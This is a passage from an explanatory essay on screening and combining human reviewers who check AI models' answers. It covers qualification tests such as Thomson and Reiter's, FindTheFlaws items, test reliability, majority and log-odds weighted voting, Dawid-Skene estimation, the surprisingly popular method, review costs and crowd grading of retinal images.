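Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe in unusual detail a test that required candidates to find specific errors. They wanted to count the factual mistakes in basketball reports that software had written from match statistics. The reports averaged 289 words and about 20 mistakes. Annotators had to mark, classify, and correct each mistake.

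In early attempts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, workers spent little time on the task and submitted poor annotations or none. This stopped when Thomson and Reiter admitted only people who held Amazon's "masters" status and a US bachelor's degree. Candidates then had to annotate a report and find at least 70% of the mistakes the researchers had already identified in it. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed went on to do the work. Thomson and Reiter paid candidates even if they failed, and paid the annotators about $20 an hour.

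The three annotators found 418 mistakes in 21 reports, and the researchers described their own annotations of the same reports as quite similar. A rough check using the published disagreements suggests that an individual annotator missed about 9% of the mistakes the group accepted. This understates the miss rate because it excludes mistakes that two or all three of them missed.

The study is good evidence that people hired online can find detailed errors if the employer tests them first. It is weaker evidence about nonexperts, because all three annotators regularly played or watched basketball. They had no basketball credentials but knew the sport well, and the test probably selected for that knowledge. Thomson and Reiter doubted that Mechanical Turk workers could do the same in a specialised field such as medicine. The pass mark also did not account for false alarms, although candidates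 who marked correct statements as mistakes would have had trouble supplying corrections.

### Choosing and scoring the items

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends answer-key items whose answers are certain, because a low score on debatable items may only reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. It also recommends matching the items to the real work in format and mix of cases, so that workers treat both alike. A few tens of items, or up to a hundred, should be enough. With fewer, workers may be able to game the test.

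When the model is good, a test with the same mix as the real work would contain too few errors to judge how well candidates catch them, so a qualification test needs a much larger share, perhaps half. Candidates who notice this may become more suspicious than they would be on the job, which would raise both their catch rate and their false rejection rate. The employer can check for this later by hiding test items in ordinary work, where errors are rare.

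A test with many errors also exposes people who answer without looking. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of whether AI models count what is in a picture or rely on what is usual, tested annotators on ten pictures. Four showed the usual number of something and six an unusual number. Anyone who answered from general knowledge would have got only the four ordinary pictures right, much as a reviewer who always defers to the model gets only its correct answers right. Candidates needed 87.5% accuracy on at least eight pictures. The researchers calculated that requiring a perfect score on eight pictures would have excluded about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators for a single mistake.

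The test should also score the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, tested undergraduates on five sound questions and five flawed ones, with a pass mark of eight out of ten. Suppose two reviewers of AI answers each score eight on a similar test. One accepts all five good answers but misses two errors, for a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of zero. The other catches all five errors but rejects two good answers, for a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 40%. If they kept up those rates while reviewing a model that answers two-option questions with 90% accuracy, the first would raise accuracy to 96% and the second would lower it to 64%.

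Candidates should also have to show where the error is. A guesser will get about half the verdicts right on a balanced test, but will pick the one wrong sentence out of eleven only 9% of the time. Asking for the location also reveals people who reject a bad answer for a bad reason. A reviewer who rejects the warfarin advice because five days seems too long gets the verdict right but misses the problem with heart valves, and will probably reject good advice for the same reason. The warfarin example also needs a box for written comments, because the error is an omission and there is no false sentence to mark.

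### FindTheFlaws as a source of test items

Writing such items takes a lot of expert time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides several sets of long, expert-checked solutions to hard problems, some correct and some flawed. For most of the flawed solutions, experts also recorded where the error is or what is wrong. The sets on medicine, law and code are the most relevant here.

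| Field | Usable material | Flawed part used in the published evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (exam questions) | 222 solutions | 160 solutions |
| Surgery | 212 solutions of about 11 sentences | 568 sentences |
| Law (contracts and evidence) | 40 solutions of about 13 sentences | 196 sentences |
| Code (Python) | 1,266 arguments about whether programs are correct | 317 programs and 613 arguments |

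The medical exam set is probably the most useful for testing reviewers, because models made all of its errors by accident. Experts wrote or edited some of the errors in other sets, and these may differ from the errors models usually make. The law set has only about ten questions, with four solutions to each, so a candidate who happens to know the rule behind one question could do well on all four of its solutions.

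The results support asking candidates to identify the error as well as give a verdict. In one set of arguments, each gives the right verdict on a program but identifies the wrong fault. Human experts correctly explained what was wrong with these arguments only 26% of the time, and the best AI model 40% of the time.

Credentials don't guarantee a good result on these items. On the medical exam set, a single clinician identified the same problem as the answer key in 34% of the flawed solutions. On the simpler task of judging whether each solution was correct, the clinician had an F1 score of 0.55, only somewhat better than the score of about 0.44 from accepting every solution. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that a reviewer accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. These results come from one person on questions chosen to be difficult, and an AI model decided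 whether their explanations matched the key. A panel of clinicians might well have done much better. Still, an employer could not have predicted from this clinician's licence how they would do at this task.

Anyone can download the sets, which limits their use in hiring. The best model in the published evaluation scored 0.94 on the medical verdicts, so candidates could also pass by pasting the questions into a chatbot. Employers could write private items in the style of FindTheFlaws, using errors made by the model that the reviewers will check. That would also keep the test up to date, since newer models may make different mistakes.

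### How many items a catch rate needs

The number of error items a test needs depends on how precisely the employer wants to know the catch rate. For a catch rate *c* and *n* error items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

If a candidate catches about 50% of errors, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 flawed solutions. The medical exam set in FindTheFlaws has enough for one test of that size, but not for two that don't overlap. An employer who randomly sampled answers from a model that is right 90% of the time would need about 960 answers to get 96 errors.

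Short tests therefore measure one person's catch rate only roughly. Someone who catches three errors out of five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Thomson and Reiter's test was better because each report contained so many mistakes. If the test report had the average of 20 mistakes, a candidate who found 14 would have a true catch rate between 46% and 88%.

Measuring a reviewer's false rejection rate takes even more items, because small differences matter. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, review breaks even at a false rejection rate of 4.4%. An employer might want a margin of error of two points to tell whether a reviewer is above or below that rate. Klie and colleagues studied a similar problem, estimating the share of wrong labels in a dataset, and found that a two-point margin takes 456 items when the true rate is 5%. They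 recommend checking at least 500.

No candidate will take a test that long. But an employer who mainly wants to know whether the group improves on the model can spread the items across reviewers and combine the results. A short test can then screen out candidates who are careless or clearly unable to do the work, while the group's results show whether review is worth paying for.

### Why the best scorers do worse afterwards

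People who score highest on a test usually do less well in their later work because some of them were lucky, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so that about two thirds fall between 0.69 and 0.81. On a 20-item test, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 0.097, which is larger than the 0.06 due to skill.

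Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Variation here means variance, the square of the standard deviation:

reliability = 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.75 × 0.25 / *n*)

For 20 items, that is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0094), or about 0.28. The best estimate of a person's true accuracy keeps only that share of the gap between their score and the average:

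estimated accuracy = 0.75 + reliability × (score − 0.75)

A candidate who scores 95% on 20 items therefore has an estimated true accuracy of 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.20, or about 0.81. They are probably better than average, but much less accurate than 95%.

| Items in the test | Reliability | Estimated true accuracy after a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
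| 200 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

A test needs about 52 items for skill to account for half of the variation in scores. At seven minutes an item, the typical pace in Recchia's first study, testing a candidate takes six hours and costs about $90 at a generalist's rate of $15 an hour. If one candidate in five passes, the employer spends about $450 on testing for each reviewer hired. It would be cheaper to screen candidates with 20 items and collect the other 32 during the trial period, when they are also doing useful work.

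Even a perfect test can only select for skill that candidates already have. If skill follows a bell curve, hiring the top tenth of candidates on a 20-item test gives a group with an average true accuracy of about 0.81, compared with about 0.86 if the test involved no luck. Both groups would still be less accurate than a model with an accuracy of 0.90. Testing is much more useful if candidates' accuracy varies by more than 0.06, and almost useless if it barely varies.

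### Whether some people really judge better

The best evidence for lasting differences comes from Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. After each year, the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. If they had mostly been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they stayed well ahead. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) puts the correlation between forecasters' results in one year and the next at about 0.65. Roughly 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top 2% each year, so luck still played a part. Some of the superforecasters' later success may also have come from having good teammates to learn from.

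A year of forecasts is also a long test. Under the assumptions above, a test would need nearly 100 items to reach a reliability of 0.65. The tournaments therefore support selecting people on a long record, but they don't show that an employer can identify the best judges in an afternoon.

Recchia and colleagues' second study, in which freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, gives a less encouraging result. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.04 among participants who saw only the model's answer, and 0.06 among those who also received its research questions. If everyone had been equally skilled, with a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.06. If skill had also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the total would have been about 0.09. It appears that nobody in the study was reliably better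 than anyone else, and that an employer who hired the top scorers would have gained nothing.

But participants had seen the model's answer and mostly came to agree with it. People who always copied the model would all score exactly 0.75, however much they differed in ability. The researchers had also screened the freelancers beforehand, which probably removed some of the weakest.

Uneven difficulty also reduces the effect of luck, which matters little on questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. Suppose each participant had a 95% chance on the 36 questions that the model got right and an 11% chance on the 12 that it got wrong. They would still average 0.74, but luck would spread their scores by only 0.035. The observed spreads of 0.04 and 0.06 would then leave room for real differences between participants of about two to five percentage points. Those chances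 are invented, but the questions did vary in difficulty. In the researchers' statistical model of how much confidence people placed in the right answer, questions differed about three times as much as people did. An employer should therefore give all candidates the same items or correct for difficulty, since a high score may otherwise only reflect an easy set of questions.

Among the ten freelancers who worked without seeing the model's answer, scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, about twice what luck alone would produce. Two of them scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answer, while two others scored 0.50 and 0.58. Removing the variation due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 0.10. If people differ that much, a test needs only about 20 items to reach a reliability of 0.5. Ten people are too few to estimate the variation confidently,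 though, and some of it may be due to effort rather than skill.

If seeing the model's answer makes people's scores more alike, an employer could ask candidates to answer some questions before seeing it, to measure what they can work out for themselves. The employer would still need to test how well they judge finished answers, since a person who can solve a problem won't necessarily spot the flaw in someone else's solution.

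### What predicts skill

A cheap general test that identified good reviewers would save employers money. In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues gave participants four reasoning tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, and at 0.15 with skill at syllogisms. The other two tests, one of which uses questions with intuitive wrong answers, showed no significant relation to accuracy. Numeracy no longer predicted how well people did in models that accounted for other factors.

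Those correlations are hard to interpret because each participant answered only four questions. If true accuracy varied by 0.06, a four-question score would be so noisy that even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with it at only about 0.26. A correlation of 0.25 would then mean that numeracy predicted skill almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that people differed by more than 0.06, or that some participants were careless and did badly on everything. If carelessness is the explanation, a numeracy test may still help screen out people who don't try, but a few answer-key items would do that too and would give the employer more information.

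Forecasting researchers have had similar results. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many ways of identifying good forecasters, including intelligence tests, personality, self-rated expertise and how often people updated their forecasts. Among measures that didn't use past accuracy, the median correlation with accuracy was 0.20. Without a record of accuracy, the best predictors were people's forecasting behaviour and how their forecasts compared with everyone else's.

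Judging people by how much they agree with each other is riskier when they review an AI's work than when they make forecasts. Forecasters tend to agree because several of them have found the same evidence, but reviewers may agree because they have all deferred to the same model. A reviewer who spots an error that the others missed would then look like a poor performer and might lose their job. Telling that reviewer apart from one who is wrong requires items with an independent answer key.

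### Where a credential is still necessary

A good record can show that someone judges well, but it doesn't give them legal authority. A reviewer who caught every error in an AI's advice about warfarin still couldn't prescribe the drug without a licence. Nor could a nonexpert sign a court filing that requires a lawyer's signature. A licence is evidence of skill, but it also identifies a person whom a regulator can discipline. Nonexperts can check drafts before the licensed professional sees them, but the professional remains responsible.

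The European Union's AI Act sets a looser requirement. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires these systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act doesn't name a degree or licence that would prove competence, so a documented catch rate might help prove it, unless a profession's rules require more.

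These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and some work in the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 26 covers people who oversee such systems in use, so it would not normally cover a crowd that grades a model's answers for training or evaluation.

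## Combining several reviewers' judgements

An employer who can't find one reviewer good enough to improve on the model can give each answer to several reviewers and combine their verdicts, most simply by majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right on 42.2% of items (0.75³) and exactly two are right on another 42.2% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the majority is right 84.4% of the time. A majority of five such reviewers would be right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of eleven 96.6%.

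Majority voting works only if reviewers are right more often than not. If five independent reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. Majority voting also depends on independence, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't make another reviewer more likely to get it wrong.

Real reviewers gain much less from voting than independent reviewers would. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people recruited through Prolific check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the reviewers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

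### Shared mistakes

The most likely reason for the small gain is that reviewers tend to be wrong about the same sentences. The researchers also counted ties as "inaccurate", which may have lowered the majority's accuracy somewhat, but ties alone are unlikely to explain a shortfall of nine points.

A result like this can occur even if only a small share of the sentences mislead most reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has an 86% chance of judging a sentence correctly if it is among the easier four fifths, but only a 30% chance if it is in the remaining fifth, perhaps because the top search result is out of date. Each reviewer is then right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five is right about 98% of the time on the easier sentences and 16% on the misleading ones, or 82% overall. A crowd of thousands would get every easier sentence right and every misleading one wrong, for a total of 80%.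 Hiring more people can't fix this, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the sentences that most reviewers misjudge.

Five reviewers checking the warfarin advice could all wrongly accept it because they found the same hospital leaflets. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn against treating such agreement as evidence that labels are valid.

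Reviewers who consult the same model can also make the same mistakes. In the first sandwiching experiment, pooling the answers of people who had used the model added less than three points on MMLU but about nine on QuALITY, where participants could check the model's claims against the story. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks differed in other ways.

Employers can use answer-key items to measure how often two reviewers are both wrong. Two independent reviewers with 75% accuracy should both be wrong on about 6% of items. In the example with misleading sentences, two reviewers would both be wrong on 11%. An employer who finds a figure that high could ask reviewers for their verdicts before showing them the model's answer, or recruit people who are likely to consult different sources.

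### How many rejections should be enough

Majority voting is also a poor rule for some reviewers, even when their mistakes are independent. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 40% of a model's errors but rejected 5% of its correct answers, which lowered its accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. The effect of five such reviewers depends on how many must reject the model's answer before the employer reverses it.

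| Rejections required, out of five | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.2% | 22.6% | 78.9% |
| Two | 66.3% | 2.3% | 94.6% |
| Three (a majority) | 31.7% | 0.1% | 93.1% |

These reviewers reject 40% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. A majority vote improves accuracy by nearly eliminating false rejections, but it catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would. Rejecting an answer whenever at least two reviewers reject it catches twice as many errors as a majority vote. Because the reviewers accept most answers, good or bad, an acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is good. A rejection is eight times as likely on a bad answer as on a good one, so it deserves more weight.

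An employer could send an answer to an expert whenever at least one reviewer rejects it. This would catch 92% of the errors, but the expert would have to check about 296 of every thousand answers. All these figures would be worse if reviewers made the same mistakes, so an employer should test several rejection thresholds on items with known answers before choosing one.

### Weighting reviewers by track record

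Reviewers with better track records should have more influence. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. If reviewers make independent mistakes and the employer knows each one's true accuracy *p*, the best possible rule gives each vote the weight

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and chooses the verdict with the larger total. This quantity is called the log-odds of being right. A reviewer with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero. One with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, and one with 90% gets 2.20. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their acceptance counts as a reason to reject.

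Suppose one reviewer with 90% accuracy rejects an answer that five reviewers with 60% accuracy accept. The lone reviewer's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other five's combined weight of 2.03, so the answer is rejected. If good and bad answers were equally common, the lone reviewer would have about a 54% chance of being right. A sixth reviewer with 60% accuracy who accepted the answer would reverse the verdict.

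When reviewers differ in ability, a simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. For example, if one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites earlier work in visual perception and cancer diagnosis in which groups whose members differed in ability also did worse than their best member.

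The employer has only an estimate of each person's accuracy, and the formula is very sensitive to high scores. A candidate who gets 19 out of 20 test items right would receive a weight of 2.94, and one who gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight and overrule everyone else. The employer should therefore correct test scores for luck before calculating weights. For the candidate with 19 right, the corrected estimate of 0.81 gives a more sensible weight of 1.45.

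The rule also gives too much weight to reviewers who share mistakes. If the five reviewers with 60% accuracy all copied the same website, their votes would provide only as much evidence as one vote, so their combined weight should be 0.41.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Employers don't always have enough items with known answers to score every reviewer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for estimating people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may record the same fact differently and the truth is unavailable.

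The method alternates between estimating the answers from the reviewers and estimating the reviewers from the answers. Suppose five reviewers check six answers.

| Answer | Amir | Beth | Carl | Dina | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
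| 4 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 6 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The calculation starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct. Amir and Beth agree with the majority on five of the six answers, so each has an estimated accuracy of 83%. Carl, Dina and Eli agree with it on four, so each gets 67%.

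Each vote then gets a log-odds weight based on these estimates. On answer 6, Amir and Beth's rejections have a combined weight of 3.22, against 2.08 for the three acceptances. The estimated probability that answer 6 is bad is therefore 76%, even though most reviewers accepted it. The other five verdicts stay the same, with probabilities between 93% and 98%.

The next step scores the reviewers again, using these probabilities in place of firm verdicts. Amir and Beth each get 76% of a point for rejecting answer 6, while the other three get 24% of a point for accepting it. Amir and Beth's estimated accuracy rises to 93%, and everyone else's falls to between 53% and 55%. With the new weights, the probability that answer 6 is bad rises to 99%. Repeating the two steps eventually brings estimated accuracy to nearly 100% for Amir and Beth and 50% for the other three, whose votes then have no effect.

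This example gives each reviewer a single accuracy and assumes that good and bad answers are equally common. The full method estimates how common each answer is and how often each reviewer gives each verdict for each true answer. With two verdicts, this means estimating each reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate, so the method can correct for a reviewer who rejects too often. A university lecture, *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), works through a case with three possible labels in which one reliable annotator's label outweighs those of a biased annotator and a spammer, with an estimated probability of 93%.

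After only six answers, the calculation rated Amir and Beth as almost certainly reliable, solely because they agreed with each other. The votes would look the same whether they were the two best reviewers or had both read the same misleading website.

The result is worse when most reviewers share a mistake. Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them bad. Four reviewers defer to the model and accept all ten, while a fifth catches both errors. The method starts from the majority verdict, which accepts everything, so it estimates the four reviewers' accuracy at 100% and the fifth's at 80%, the reverse of the true figures. Further rounds reinforce the wrong ranking. An employer can guard against this by including items with known answers in the table and fixing their verdicts at those answers, so that reviewers who miss real errors lose influence.

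Dawid and Skene's method also struggles when people are good at different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant about the other. As the amount of data grows, majority voting's error rate falls exponentially, but Dawid and Skene's falls much more slowly because their method uses the same error rates for a worker on both types. An employer with a mixed queue of legal and medical answers should therefore estimate each reviewer's accuracy separately for each subject.

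*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that simple voting also does well on real data, outperforming most of the more elaborate models on many crowdsourced datasets. The elaborate models seem most useful when each item gets few votes or some reviewers judge very poorly, since a large crowd of reasonably good reviewers leaves them fewer errors to correct.

### A few good reviewers or the whole crowd

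Employers can also drop the weaker reviewers instead of giving them less weight. A small group of the best reviewers keeps most of the benefit of averaging without the votes of people who know little. For example, if three of nine independent reviewers have 80% accuracy and the other six have 60%, a majority of all nine is right 86% of the time. A majority of the best three is right 90% of the time at a third of the cost, compared with 80% for any one of them alone.

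Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this idea in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 existing datasets. They found that the average judgement of five knowledgeable people was accurate across a wide range of conditions. An employer only needs to know which people are probably among the better judges, not who is best, so the strategy can work with an unreliable test. The test must still help identify better reviewers, because if three were picked at random from the nine in the example, their majority would be right only 74% of the time.

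*Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that choosing people by their scores on screening tests modestly improved group accuracy on a realistic face-matching task, and that combining their decisions improved it further.

Choosing reviewers by how much they contribute to the group may work better than choosing them by past accuracy. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measured each person's contribution by how much the crowd's score changes when that person's judgements are left out. By this measure, someone with an unremarkable overall score who is right when most people are wrong contributes much more than someone who is usually right about the same things as everyone else.

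The researchers tested this weighting on 104 current events that volunteers had forecast on a public website. Of 1,233 volunteers, 420 had forecast at least ten events, and 220 of those made a positive contribution. The combined forecasts were scored from 0 to 100, where always answering fifty-fifty earns 75. The researchers calculated the weights for each event from the other events only, so that volunteers weren't judged on the event being predicted.

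| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420 forecasters, equal weights | 83.7 |
| 220 forecasters, weighted by past score | 80.1 |
| All 420 forecasters, weighted by past score | 77.4 |

Weighting forecasters by contribution closed about 28% of the gap between the simple average's score and a perfect score. Weighting them by past score made the forecasts worse than the simple average. This doesn't contradict the log-odds rule, because that rule assumes that mistakes are independent and accuracy is known, and neither is true for forecasters following the same news. Budescu and Chen argue that when nearly everyone does well on some events and badly on others, absolute scores are little help in identifying who knows something extra.

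Contribution seems well suited to reviewing AI outputs, since an employer would most want reviewers who catch errors that others miss. Nobody in this study reviewed an AI's work, though, and measuring contribution still requires items with known answers. The measure could also reward luck, because someone who rejects answers at random will sometimes be the only person to catch an error. The employer therefore needs to test each reviewer on enough items for false rejections to show up as well.

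In their second study, on professional forecasts for the European economy, the equally weighted average of the top contributors predicted inflation best with six people. With fewer than three, it did worse than the average of everyone. They arrived at six by trying every group size on the same data, so it may not be the best size elsewhere. For economic growth, assigning equal probability to every outcome did better than both the whole crowd and the weighted crowd, so the forecasters apparently had no useful knowledge that a better formula could extract.

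### Choosing reviewers without an answer key

If most reviewers are usually right, accurate people will tend to agree with them. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used this to pick out good decision-makers when nobody knows the right answers. On a question with two options, a reviewer with accuracy *p* agrees with a colleague of accuracy *q* either when both are right or when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, then

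expected agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time agrees with a colleague who is right 70% of the time on 62% of items, while a reviewer who is right 60% of the time agrees with that colleague on 54%. If the colleague is right half the time, both reviewers agree with them on 50% of items, so we can't use agreement to tell which reviewer is more accurate. If the colleague is right 40% of the time, the better reviewer agrees with them less often than the worse one does.

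Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets by comparing each person's average agreement with everyone else to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 among 40 dermatologists looking for melanoma. It was 0.84 both for 90 political forecasters and for 99 people judging which of two cities was larger. Between 20 and 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers reliably. The medical results come from specialists, so they show that the method can rank experts but provide little evidence that it can rank nonexperts on medical questions.

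Keeping the reviewers who agree most with the others fails on what Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases, in which most people are wrong. It can also fail when subgroups share mistakes to different degrees. Both problems are likely when people review a model's work. Nonexperts in Recchia and colleagues' first study missed most of the model's mistakes, so an employer who used this method could easily have selected those who deferred most to the model.

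*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a method for questions that most people get wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. If 60% say yes but the average prediction is that 80% will, then the correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted. The predictions show that some people know both the truth and the common misconception.

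The same could happen with the warfarin advice. Reviewers who see nothing wrong with it will expect almost everyone to accept it, but a reviewer who knows about heart valves will expect most others to miss the problem. If reviewers predict on average that 90% will accept the advice, but only 70% do, the employer should reject it despite the majority's approval.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, the only topic studied with Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which gave the method few chances to overturn the majority.

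The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. If no reviewer knows about heart valves, the advice will be as popular as everyone expected. Small panels are also a problem, because one unexpected vote out of five could easily be chance. A reviewer with a confident but mistaken objection may also expect to be outvoted, so several such reviewers could make a wrong answer surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues add that people might deliberately predict low support for an answer they want to win, though an employer can discourage this by paying for accurate predictions.

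### Ruling out wrong options

Someone who can't choose the right answer may still know that one of the options is wrong. If three people each correctly rule out a different option in a four-option question, the remaining option is the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to measure a model's accuracy from this kind of partial knowledge. The method is intended for experts in narrow fields, such as a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease but can't say what it is.

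For each question, the employer picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the employer records it as a complementary label, meaning an option known to be wrong. The employer then checks how often the model avoided the options that specialists ruled out. A model that answers correctly always avoids them. With *K* options, a model that answers incorrectly picks the ruled-out one with probability 1 / (*K* − 1), because each wrong option was equally likely to be chosen. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is estimated by

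accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. The formula triples any error in *q*, so complementary labels are much less informative than full answers. An employer would need about 335 complementary labels to match the precision of 100 questions with known answers, and more if there were more options. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimates were too noisy to be useful.

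Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels for their experiments from answers they already had, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people can supply such labels. The method assumes that the specialists are always right, and it is very sensitive to their mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options were correct, the estimate for the model above would fall from 85% to 73%. Nonexperts would probably make mistakes more often than that on hard questions.

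Letting reviewers choose which option to rule out would make the model look almost perfect, because they would pick the most obviously wrong option, which the model would nearly always avoid too. Employers therefore need to assign the option at random and let reviewers say that they don't know, but the uncertain cases then drop out, and the remaining questions may be easier than average. Used carefully, the method can help evaluate a model, but it helps check individual answers before use only when the model chooses an option that a reviewer has ruled out.

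### What a combined verdict costs

Careful review by several nonexperts can cost as much as review by one expert. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 to research each question for about 20 minutes, so three freelancers would cost $52.50 per question. The same money would buy 20 minutes from an expert who charges $157.50 an hour, which is above the highest platform median for lawyers and near the top of the range for doctors.

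An employer can save some of this by hiring a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. The verdict is the same as with a majority of three, because a third vote can't change the result once two people agree. Two independent reviewers who are each 75% accurate disagree on 37.5% of items, so the average cost falls to $41.56.

For quick checks, a crowd can cost less than a doctor, depending on the doctor's pay. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study completed about 25 ratings an hour. At a generalist's rate of $15 an hour, 5.5 ratings would cost about $3.30, less than half as much as one rating from a doctor who works at the same speed for $180 an hour. But one rating from a doctor paid $37 an hour would cost about $1.50, less than the crowd.

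The employer should compare the freelancers' verdicts with the model's, which were already right 75% of the time in that study and cost nothing to copy. If three freelancers reach the 84.4% accuracy that independence would allow, they cost about $62 per correct verdict. But they add only 9.4 percentage points to the model's accuracy, so each additional correct verdict costs $560. If shared mistakes kept the group at 80%, each additional correct verdict would cost $1,050. An expert who charged $60 an item and was right 90% of the time would bring that down to $400, but the employer would have to measure the expert's accuracy too.

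## Medicine: images, records and written advice

In medicine, nonexpert crowds have done best with images and worst with written advice. In most of the image studies, researchers needed labelled images to train software, so the crowds classified images themselves instead of checking an AI's answers. These studies show that people can learn to recognise a sign of disease from examples, which is only part of checking an AI's work.

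### Damage in the retina

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and screening programmes pay trained graders to look for the damage in photographs. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents an image to sort 84 photographs into healthy and unhealthy. Two clinicians and two senior graders had already agreed on the answers. Individual workers correctly labelled 87% of the unhealthy images (sensitivity) and 71% of the healthy ones (specificity).

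One worker with those rates would raise many false alarms. If 300 out of 1,000 diabetic patients had retinal damage, the worker would flag 261 of them, along with 203 of the 700 patients without damage. Workers also find severe damage more easily than mild damage. In an earlier study by the same team, they caught at least 96% of severe abnormalities but only 61% to 79% of mild ones.

Mitry and colleagues ran the task with three groups of workers. One was open to workers without Amazon's "masters" status, which Amazon gives to people who have done very well on many tasks. Another admitted only masters. The third was also open to workers without masters status, but they first had to score at least 80% on 16 practice images. The researchers compared the groups by AUC, which here is roughly the chance that an unhealthy image gets more "unhealthy" votes than a healthy one.

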